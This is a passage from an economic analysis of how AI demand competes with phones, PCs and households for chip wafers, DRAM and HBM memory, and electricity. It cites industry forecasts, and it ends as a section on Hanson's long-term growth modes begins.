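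People who expect growth to continue can point to the number of chip factories under construction. AlphaSense reports that TSMC is working on nearly 20 factories and plans to start volume production of N3 in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, with new N3 factories in Tainan and Japan following in 2028. TSMC is also in talks about using capacity at Terafab, a factory project backed by Elon Musk. Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to push some customers towards Samsung and Intel. Samsung has already won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, alongside TSMC.

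Packaging has even more alternatives. ASE and Amkor, which specialise in packaging, have taken on CoWoS work, and Google and Amazon use Intel's competing method for some of their chips. According to a transcript from Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC still described packaging as short in July but welcomed rival packagers because every chip they package needs a wafer that TSMC can sell. The growth rate of CoWoS capacity is falling. Capacity rose about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and analysts expect about 1.4-fold in 2026. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, since extra packaging is useless without chips to package.

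Most of these additions affect when the slowdown comes and how severe it is. Even if a rival doubled the world's advanced capacity overnight, AI would get only about one more doubling, which takes 13 months at current rates. The optimists' best argument is that supply has recently grown much faster than the industry's history suggests, and that AI companies can afford to pay for more.

TSMC's forecast implies a slowdown. AlphaSense reports that TSMC expects its AI accelerator revenue to grow at an average annual rate in the mid to high 50s of percent from 2024 to 2029, or roughly 9.5-fold in total. Epoch AI's estimates of what the four designers spent on logic and packaging suggest that this spending more than doubled in 2025. If TSMC's AI revenue followed the same path, the forecast leaves growth of about 45% a year for the remaining four years.

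Management added that the true figure would probably be higher. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its forecast for total growth in 2026 twice since the spring, most recently to 44%. If wafers grew 45% a year, AI computing would still almost double every year. That would be a marked slowdown for AI companies, from 2.5 times a year, but phone makers might not get much relief, because AI would still be growing faster than the supply of wafers in most of the cases above.

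## Memory chips

Everyone who buys a phone or a PC also buys DRAM, so people outside the industry are most likely to notice AI's growth in the memory market. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, implies that the world's DRAM makers had about $41 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter of 2026 they had more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). If they sold about 15% more bits, the average price of a bit had roughly quadrupled.

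AI chips used about 90% of HBM in 2025, but HBM has almost no other use, so we can infer little about phones and PCs from that share. S&P Global (2026) points out that the same production lines make HBM and standard DRAM. A wafer not used for HBM can be made into laptop memory instead, so the relevant pool is all DRAM wafers.

### From bits to wafers

Analysts usually count memory in bits, so estimating AI's share of wafers requires converting bits to wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM in 2026, equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. HBM therefore makes up about 9% (7 ÷ 80) of DRAM demand in bits.

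A bit of HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. That gives:

HBM's share of wafers = (HBM's bits × 3) ÷ (HBM's bits × 3 + all other bits)

Of every 100 bits, 8.75 are HBM. These use as much silicon as 26 ordinary bits, and adding the other 91 gives a total equivalent to about 117 ordinary bits. HBM's share of wafers is therefore 26 ÷ 117, or 22%. Chiam and colleagues expect HBM4, the newest generation, to use close to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, which would raise the share to 28%.

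TrendForce publishes shares in both units, which allows a direct check. The figures below come from *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), on DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price site. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| End of year | HBM's share of bits | HBM's share of wafers | Wafer area per bit, compared with ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
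| 2025 | 8% | 18% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 9% | 22% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 13% | 30% | 2.9 times |

The two firms agree on 22% for 2026. Taiwan's Commercial Times arrived at nearly 20%, according to TrendForce News' *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). But the newspaper's figure includes graphics memory and is based on a guess about how much memory AI services would need, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

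### Ordinary memory in AI servers

HBM is only part of the memory that AI uses. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a "KV cache", which saves recomputing them. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) gives the size of this cache:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × conversations × bytes per number

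A hypothetical model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number would need a cache of about 33 gigabytes for one conversation of 100,000 tokens. An AI chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM could hold eight such caches but would have almost no room left for the model. Operators therefore move the less active caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives.

AI agents add to the demand for memory because they spend much of their time running tools on ordinary processors, which need their own memory. TrendForce expects AI systems to go from one ordinary processor for every four or eight AI chips to about one per AI chip.

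Some of this memory is the same kind that phones use. Nvidia's Vera processor uses LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM. In the original design, one rack of Vera processors and Rubin chips held over 50 terabytes of it, which the trade newspaper DIGITIMES compares to the memory of 4,500 premium phones.

None of the sources gives AI's share of ordinary server memory directly, but they give limits. TrendForce News' *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026) quotes Joseph Wu, an executive at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, who expects ordinary server DRAM to take more than 40% of all bits in 2026. I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* reports TrendForce's forecast that AI servers will make up 17% of the servers shipped in 2026 and 74% of their value. Their share of server DRAM is probably above 17%, because they hold more memory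 than the average server, and below 74%, because much of their value is in their AI chips.

| What counts as AI's memory | Share of bits | Share of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM alone | 9% | 22% |
| HBM and 17% of ordinary server DRAM | 16% | 28% |
| HBM and 74% of ordinary server DRAM | 38% | 48% |
| HBM and all server DRAM | 49% | 56% |

AI's share of wafers is therefore probably between 28% and 48%. The last row includes servers that run payrolls and websites. It may also be too high, because *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a summary of research by the firm Gartner, puts servers at only 38% of bits. If that figure includes HBM, the last row falls to about 47% of wafers.

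### Who gets the new wafers

TrendForce News puts the growth of DRAM capacity at 10% to 15% a year. That range seems to count bits, and each new manufacturing process fits more bits on a wafer, so the number of wafers probably grows more slowly. Combining several possible growth rates with TrendForce's wafer shares shows how much of the increase goes to HBM:

| Yearly growth in DRAM wafers | HBM's part of the increase, 2026 | HBM's part of the increase, 2027 |
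|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102% | 190% |
| 10% | 62% | 110% |
| 15% | 49% | 83% |

HBM alone takes at least about half of the new wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues say it absorbs most of them, which fits the upper two rows better than the third. In 2027, HBM would pass the marginal threshold even without counting AI's ordinary memory, unless wafer output grows by more than about 11%.

### Prices, phones and PCs

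Large customers buy DRAM at contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers every quarter or so. TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn as AI Server Demand* reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

Accounts of the later quarters differ. In July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13% to 18% for the third quarter. In October, TrendForce relayed press reports that put the rise at about 40%, and IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* repeats that figure.

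| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue | Change in ordinary DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | +81% | +93% to 98% |
| Q2 2026 | $155 billion | +59% | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | $193 billion | +24.5% | +13% to 18%, or about +40% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | | | +10% to 15%, or about +20% |

The lower figure for the third quarter fits the revenue better. If all prices had risen by 40%, that revenue would mean makers had sold 11% fewer bits. HBM makes the comparison less certain, because its price is set once a year and holds down the average price.

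Buyers with no connection to AI paid more too. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 8 July forecast that contract prices for consumer DRAM, an older type used in many household devices, would rise much faster than those for server memory. The big makers were leaving that market to concentrate on servers. Some demand for consumer DRAM comes from AI, through networking equipment and server drives, so this isn't a perfect test.

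The spot market was already quieter by then. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), dated 22 July, describes sellers holding back and buyers refusing to pay rising prices. Contract price increases also slowed over the year.

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that phone shipments would fall by 8.4% in 2026 and PC shipments by 10.4%, as memory costs pushed up phone prices by 13% and PC prices by 17%. It also expected entry-level PCs to disappear by 2028. If shipments fall that much, phones and PCs will use less memory in total unless the average phone has 9% more memory and the average PC 12% more, which is unlikely while memory costs are pushing up their prices. Phone production was down only 1.7% in the first quarter, but TrendForce expected a sharper drop in the second.

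However, MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*, a Russian summary of TrendForce's research, says that suppliers delivered the agreed volumes to PC makers in every quarter of 2026. PC makers were even buying more because they feared a shortage in 2027, so they were stockpiling memory while selling fewer PCs. The third sign is much clearer for phones. Suppliers kept moving capacity from phone memory to servers while phone makers ran out of cheap stock.

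A slump in phone and PC shipments would free only a modest amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in consumer shipments would release about 11,000 million gigabits. That equals almost a third of HBM demand in bits, but a wafer yields a third as many bits when it is used for HBM. Even if makers converted all the freed capacity, HBM supply would rise by only about 11%.

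### Contracts and investment

By late 2026, nearly half of DRAM purchases were made under long-term contracts with price caps, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The big North American cloud companies had negotiated multi-year deals and were ordering additional server memory. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* says the leading Korean and US suppliers were concentrating on their core cloud customers.

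Even with priority, AI companies can't get all the memory they want. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) reports that Nvidia's suppliers planned to meet only about 60% of its estimated 2027 need for low-power DRAM. Nvidia responded by halving the memory in its Vera Rubin modules so it could ship more of them. TrendForce still thinks AI servers could overtake phones as the largest users of this memory between 2028 and 2030.

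Memory makers first responded by changing what their existing factories produced. TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers* (2025) describes Samsung cutting production of NAND flash, the memory in storage drives, to make more DRAM, while SK Hynix converted factory space to HBM. Samsung's cuts spread the shortage to NAND, even though NAND doesn't use DRAM wafers.

New factories take longer. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a blog post that relays TrendForce's figures, puts the 2026 capital spending of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron at about $54 billion. DRAM makers earned more than three times that in the third quarter alone. Much of the spending was for HBM equipment and newer processes, which explains why bit supply was growing by only a mid-teens percentage. Micron's new plant in Idaho won't open before 2027, and Samsung's next one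 won't open before 2028. Nanya is also building a factory, on which it plans to spend about $17 billion.

### When ordinary DRAM became more profitable

AI's demand for memory has pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM so far that makers now have less reason to produce HBM. A maker deciding what to do with a wafer compares the revenue from each use:

HBM revenue per wafer ÷ ordinary DRAM revenue per wafer = HBM's price per bit relative to ordinary DRAM ÷ its wafer area per bit relative to ordinary DRAM

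At an area ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM to match its revenue per wafer, and it also costs more to make. According to DRAMeXchange, HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, used to sell for four to five times as much as server DRAM. At those prices, an HBM wafer brought in 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue as an ordinary one. TrendForce expected the price ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. At a ratio of two, an HBM wafer would bring in a third less revenue than an ordinary one.

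TrendForce estimates that a common 64-gigabyte server module overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026. HBM's yearly contracts had locked in the old prices while other memory prices doubled. Some suppliers moved capacity back to ordinary DRAM, and customers who wanted more HBM had to offer higher prices.

Even a big price increase may not raise HBM's revenue per wafer to that of ordinary DRAM in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. In TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*, GF Securities expects the contract price of ordinary DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte, or $2 per gigabit. HBM4 would then cost 1.5 to 2.75 times as much per bit, which is still too little. The comparison mixes two firms' forecasts, but it makes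 TrendForce's forecast of a 30% wafer share for HBM in 2027 look optimistic. To reach that share, HBM would have to sell near or above the top of TrendForce's price range, or makers would have to accept lower returns to keep their AI customers.

HBM has already fallen short of forecasts twice. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reports TrendForce's prediction that HBM would make up 10% of DRAM bits in 2025, but the later estimate was 8%. For 2026, TrendForce first expected HBM consumption to grow by 70%. A rise from 8% to 9% of a total that grows by 15% implies that HBM grows by about 30%, and by less than 50% even if rounding hides part of the gain. Price is one possible reason. Another is that makers were struggling to produce HBM4 at the speeds Nvidia wanted, as Chiam and colleagues report.

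Higher memory prices also limit AI's share because cloud companies have finite budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. On those figures, the amount left for everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the processors in AI chips, would fall by 9% in 2027. That can't go on for long, because memory is useless without processors.

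Chip designers are trying to use less HBM as a result. TrendForce (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip, and that several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their own chips. With a third less HBM per chip, the same supply of memory dies would be enough for 50% more chips.

### A cycle or a lasting shift

Memory has a long history of booms and busts, and there is a good case that the current shortage is part of another. Makers were already cutting production of older DRAM in 2025, before the shortage (Pant, 2025, in *Forecast*). IDC (2026), another market research firm, names AI as the main cause of the shortage but says that "deliberate supply discipline" made it worse. Companies were also due to replace many ageing servers, whether or not they used AI, and buyers were stockpiling.

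The size of the price rise doesn't help decide between the explanations. In March 2026, Pant expected demand to exceed supply by 6.3% and prices to rise by 125%. Buyers evidently buy only slightly less memory when its price doubles, so a small shortfall from any cause can raise prices a lot. HBM's share of wafers rose from 18% to 22% in 2026, which left about 5% less for ordinary DRAM than if HBM's share had stayed at 18%. That is nearly as large as Pant's shortfall, but production cuts of a few percent would have had a similar effect.

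Quantities are more informative. Phone makers used less memory while prices and total supply were both rising, so other buyers must have outbid them, and the extra bits went to servers. In an ordinary boom, memory use would have risen in phones, PCs and servers together. But these figures don't separate server memory bought for AI from server memory bought to replace old machines.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. SK Hynix said in August 2026 that it expected the shortage to last through 2030, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that memory makers generally warn of shortages until 2029 or 2030. Customers who believe this are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. Acer's chief executive has accused the makers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer, as a PC maker, buys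 memory and would benefit from lower prices.

TrendForce is less committed to either side and expects an earlier end. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* describes TrendForce's two scenarios from late November. In the main scenario, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the start of 2028, as new factories open and server growth slows. In the pessimistic scenario, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027, because smaller cloud companies cut investment, the US tightens export controls and the whole supply chain runs down its stocks.

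IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies reduced their orders for both DRAM and NAND in the last quarter of 2026. The cuts were a small test of how deep demand is. Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM, but TrendForce expects NAND to be in oversupply again in 2027. Even after lowering its forecast, it expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% that year.

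### The verdict, and what would reverse it

AI has probably reached the marginal threshold for DRAM wafers. If wafer output grew by 10% in 2026, HBM took 62% of the increase. For AI to take the rest, the ordinary DRAM in AI servers had to grow by about 16% if the 48% row of the earlier table is right, or by about 150% if the 28% row is right. AI server shipments were growing by more than 20% a year, and memory per server was also rising, so growth was probably fast enough if the true share is about midway between the two rows. If output grew by 15%, the ordinary DRAM in AI servers had to grow by at least 36%, which is less certain.

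The verdict is therefore "reached at the margin", with moderate confidence. It isn't "reached in share", because on most of these estimates AI still uses less than half of the wafers. Phone makers have been displaced in the sense used here, since they bought less while prices rose. The case that PC makers have been displaced is weaker until their purchases fall as well as their sales.

Any of three developments would reverse this conclusion. Phones, PCs and other non-AI products could use more memory in total for a full year. HBM could still be near 22% of wafers at the end of 2027 instead of rising to 30%. Or companies could draw down their stocks, showing that much of the memory bought for AI servers in 2026 had gone into storage.

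Falling prices alone would not show that AI's share had stopped growing. If new factories raised wafer output by 25% in 2028 and AI's use grew by 40%, the marginal threshold would rise to 62%. Phones and PCs could then get more memory every year while AI's share kept growing.

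## Electricity

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and 23% of Ireland's. The world has many separate pools of electricity under the earlier test, which asks whether one user could take up what another gives up. A data centre in Virginia cannot use the power a household in India saves by switching off its lights. Long lines lose some of the electricity they carry and take years to build. Memory chips are small and light enough to ship anywhere, so phone makers around the world compete for the same supply.

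Unless stated otherwise, the figures below cover data centres of every kind, including those that run payrolls and stream films.

### The world as a single pool

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year. That growth rate implies roughly 260 TWh for 2020, so the plateau of the 2010s had ended by then. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their use rose by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025.

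The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025, up 3%. That gives:

marginal threshold = 3% ÷ 17% = 18%

Data centres started the year with a share of 1.5%, so they took about 8% of the growth in demand. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) names industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main sources of growth. (Ember's world total, used earlier, is higher, probably because it includes losses on the way to customers. It would lower data centres' 2025 share to 1.5%.)

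The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 14% a year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's forecast that total electricity demand will grow 3.6% a year to 33,600 TWh. Data centres would then use 2.8% of all electricity, below the 25% threshold.

Investors seem to agree that the amounts are small. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no general increase for energy companies from AI. The exceptions included makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment.

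### AI-focused data centres

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, so their marginal threshold was only 6%. Their share of world consumption was at most 0.7%, if other data centres did not cut their use. All data centres together added 70 TWh, and if the AI-focused ones accounted for the whole increase, their use rose from 140 to 210 TWh.

As a rough check, Epoch AI's estimate of AI chips' power comes to about 20 gigawatts (GW) with overheads, or 175 TWh in a year of continuous running.

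The growth rate is harder to check. The earlier figures for computing and efficiency imply that the power needed to run the world's AI chips should have more than doubled in 2025. Some of the gap may come from AI chips waiting to be switched on, or from chips in buildings that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused. The table therefore includes a faster rate of 85%, the middle of the earlier estimates for power. Every row starts from the upper limit of 210 TWh and assumes that world electricity grows by 3.6% a year.

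| Yearly growth in AI's use | AI's use in 2030 | Marginal threshold | Reaches it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (IEA projection) | 630 TWh | 15% | 2041 |
| 50% | 1,600 TWh | 7% | 2031 |
| 85% | 4,600 TWh | 4% | 2028 |

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030, which implies yearly percentage growth half that of 2025. It says shortages of chips, grid connections and capital have made faster growth less likely in the near term. The case in the last row of the table would require more chips and power stations than are being built.

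Even the 2028 date would not mean that other users had to cut back. The 3.6% is a forecast of growth in electricity demand, not a limit on how fast supply can grow. If data centres needed more, power companies could increase total output faster, given a few years' notice.

Efficiency gains have not kept AI's electricity use from rising so far. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still rose by half, so they could have done about 15 times as much of the same work. Much of the gain instead went into harder work, such as reasoning and agentic tasks, which can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

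### The United States

The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that US consumption grew by 2% in 2025 and that data centres contributed around half of the increase. American data centres were therefore about halfway to their marginal threshold.

To estimate the date, suppose that the United States uses 4,200 TWh a year. According to the IEA, the country accounted for 45% of the world's data centre consumption in 2024, or about 187 TWh, which is 4.5% of its total use. Data centres' half of the 2025 increase in total use is 42 TWh, so their use grew by about 22% and their threshold was 9%. If data centres' use and total use both kept growing at their 2025 rates, data centres would reach the threshold in 2028. If total use instead grew by 2.8% a year, as it did in 2024, they would reach their threshold in 2030.

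US wholesale prices for electricity itself show no sign of a national shortage. The IEA reports that the average US price in the second quarter of 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier, while prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% because gas became more expensive. But the national average hides problems in particular regions.

### Ireland, which crossed the threshold and came back

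Ireland has the best data of any grid discussed here. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes yearly electricity consumption for data centres and for everyone else. The split isn't perfect, because the CSO identifies data centres by methods such as searching for operators' names. The table compares data centres' share at the start of each year with that year's marginal threshold.

| Year | Growth in data centres' use | Share at start of year | Marginal threshold | Change in everyone else's use |
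|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22% | 9% | 10% | +10 GWh |
| 2021 | 32% | 11% | 17% | +468 GWh |
| 2022 | 31% | 14% | 15% | +58 GWh |
| 2023 | 20% | 18% | 13% | −309 GWh |
| 2024 | 10% | 21% | 43% | +688 GWh |
| 2025 | 10% | 22% | 34% | +394 GWh |

From 2018 to 2023, data centres nearly tripled their consumption, while the combined consumption of all other users fell from 24,548 to 24,242 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousandth of a TWh). Data centres therefore accounted for slightly more than all of the country's growth in consumption over that period. Then their growth halved, the threshold jumped to 43%, and consumption by all other users reached a new high.

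The main reason was probably political. ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23% of Ireland’s electricity supply in 2025* (2026) describes an effective moratorium on new grid connections from 2021. Data centres that already had connections could keep adding servers, which may be why growth stayed above 30% through 2022. The figures don't show that data centres outbid households in 2023 either, since a fall of 1.3% could come from mild weather or high bills.

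Ireland also shows that extrapolating from a few years of growth can be unreliable. Between 2020 and 2022, the ratio of data centres' electricity use to everyone else's grew by about 30% a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a crossover in 2028, while extrapolating the growth between 2023 and 2025 gives 2041. According to ITPro, the IEA had predicted that data centres would use a third of Ireland's electricity by 2026. Reaching a third from 23% would require the ratio to rise by about 65% in one year.

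The moratorium ended in December 2025. The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026) cites an estimate, commissioned by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, that data centres add €90 a year to the average household's bill.

### Capacity prices on the PJM grid

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC, including Virginia and its huge cluster of data centres. A grid can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still run short in the few hours when demand peaks, such as on a hot afternoon, so PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. This availability is called capacity, and it is priced in dollars per megawatt (MW) per day.

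The prices below come from *AN INVESTIGATION OF PJMs CAPACITY MARKET* (2026), a New Jersey state report. Each year runs from June to May. The last three auctions had a price cap, and the third column shows how much more they would have cost without it.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Extra cost without the cap | Shortfall in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | none |
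| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $3.2 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $9.9 billion | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $13.3 billion | 6,831 MW |

The first two cap figures follow from estimates by PJM's independent market monitor, reported by Utility Dive. Phillips gives the third in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* and also cites PJM's simulation of an uncapped price of $554.72. The official price alone would make the market look calm since 2026/27, even though the shortage was getting worse.

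The monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest capacity auction, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Phillips advises caution because the $6.3 billion figure was preliminary and the monitor has argued for putting data centres in a separate auction.

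If the estimate is right, the latest auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centres, or roughly $200 per MW-day. That is still seven times the 2024/25 price, so other causes such as plant closures must matter a lot. But the estimate leaves out some of the data centres' effect because the price was capped. In PJM's simulation, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, nearly $20 billion more than the estimated cost without data centres. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable.

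Supply has barely responded. PJM (2026) reports that the latest auction cleared only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants. It also reports that total capacity on offer rose by 3,447 MW, compared with 956 MW the year before, but the increase from gas came mainly from higher reliability ratings, coal plants that had switched to gas, and plants that had skipped the previous auction.

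Data centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, or nearly 6 GW a year, according to a PJM forecast quoted by Howland (2026) in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. Even if only half of this growth happens, data centres would add more demand each year than the 2.2 GW by which supply rose, on average, in the last two auctions. According to the New Jersey report, uncertainty about data centre growth and possible changes to the market's rules are deterring investors.

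So far, PJM's other customers have paid more and have a smaller margin of safety, but they have not lost power. PJM's planned reserve for 2028/29 is 14.7%, which is below its reliability standard but doesn't mean that blackouts will follow. Customers pay more even if they live far from the data centres. Phillips quotes David Lapp, Maryland's official ratepayer advocate, as saying that hardly any of the data centres are in Maryland.

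### Why the Texas queue overstates demand

In August 2026, developers were asking to connect 474 GW of new demand to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

The 474 GW can't be a forecast, because the data centres in the queue would use about 3,700 TWh a year if they all ran at full power, nearly eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

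Requesting a grid connection costs much less than building a data centre. A developer that needs one site can apply for several and build wherever approval comes first, and several developers can plan sites for the same customer. The IEA adds that developers often request a larger connection than a data centre needs at first, then add servers gradually. Each of these requests is counted at its full size on the day it arrives.

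Texas has been trying to find out which proposed projects are real. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large projects had to put up $50,000 per MW by 24 July to enter the first group study, called Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a 1-GW site, a tiny fraction of the site's cost. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says that, under draft rules, a developer that withdraws would get back only 20% of what remains after costs.

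On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. The grid operator, ERCOT, paused the study and stopped approving new data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results of ERCOT's sorting in September:

| Category | Projects | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
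| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

(These add up to 497 GW, so they don't match the August total exactly.)

The top tier contains only 13% of the demand, or 66.4 GW, but even that may overstate what will be used. Running at full power, it would use about 580 TWh a year, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add 465 TWh of annual use by 2030. Either the top tier will come online slowly and run well below its requested power, or the IEA's projection is much too low.

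As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed its approvals, and its audit reports were due on 10 December. A separate pause on environmental permits ended in November, which some news stories reported as the end of the freeze.

A long queue shows that developers want connections faster than the grid can provide them, but it is a poor measure of how much electricity they will use. A pause in new connections makes it a worse measure, because consumption then depends on the regulator.

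### Ways around the grid

AI companies could probably outbid most households for electricity, but regulators prevent this by making data centres wait or accept conditions. Developers therefore have strong reasons to need less power from the grid.

Data centres can generate power on site, usually with gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. At full output, 27 GW would supply a quarter of the 950 TWh it projects. The real contribution would be smaller if the 27 GW includes spare generators, because a data centre without a dependable grid connection has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, so a data centre that avoids the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

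Flexible demand looks more promising, because capacity is scarce only at the peak. A data centre that switched to batteries or its own generators for the 50 tightest hours of the year would still use the grid more than 99% of the time, and PJM wouldn't need to buy capacity for it. PJM is developing such a scheme, called Connect and Manage. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. However, many of these will be used to smooth sudden power swings from AI servers, and it isn't clear how long they could power a whole site.

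Developers can also build elsewhere, because data is much easier to transmit than electricity. In a region with spare supply, a large, steady customer can even lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of plants and lines. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's area, so the pause may not apply there. Ireland pushed developers away from Dublin during its moratorium. Its new rules require large data centres to provide enough on-site generation to cover their full demand and, within six years, to get 80% of their yearly electricity from new renewable projects.

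All three options make it less likely that data centres take electricity from other users. They also make the statistics less useful, because grid figures may not include power that a site generates for itself.

### Verdicts by region

| Pool | Data centres' share | Their part of recent growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 1.7% | 8% | Not reached |
| United States, 2025 | about 5% | about half | Not reached |
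| Ireland, 2025 | 23% | 64% | Not reached, though at the margin in 2023 |
| PJM capacity, 2028/29 | | more than all, on forecasts | Reached at the margin |

The conclusion for the world should hold for several years. The conclusion for the United States could change by 2028, depending mostly on whether total electricity supply keeps growing by only 2% a year. The conclusion for Ireland could change back now that its moratorium has ended.

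The verdict for PJM is provisional because it rests on a forecast for a year that hasn't begun. PJM plans a "backstop" purchase of 6,831 MW on 15-year contracts, which would cover the latest shortfall. Phillips reports that federal regulators accepted the plan in September but suspended it until the end of February 2027, and that PJM has since proposed to start buying in March. If new plants come online on that scale every year, or if PJM's forecast turns out to include as many phantom data centres as the Texas queue, the verdict would return to "not reached".

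It is too early to draw a conclusion about Texas. Its peak demand is rising quickly, but nobody can say how much of the growth comes from data centres until the audit separates real projects from speculative ones.

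## Human work and the whole economy

In the largest version of the threshold argument, the entrant is AI and the pool is all human work, or the output of the whole world economy. This version has rough historical precedents, because small, fast-growing parts of the economy seem to have taken over the rest at least twice.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. His first model is a sum of several exponentials. Each term, or "growth mode", starts at its own size and doubles in its own fixed time.

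| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

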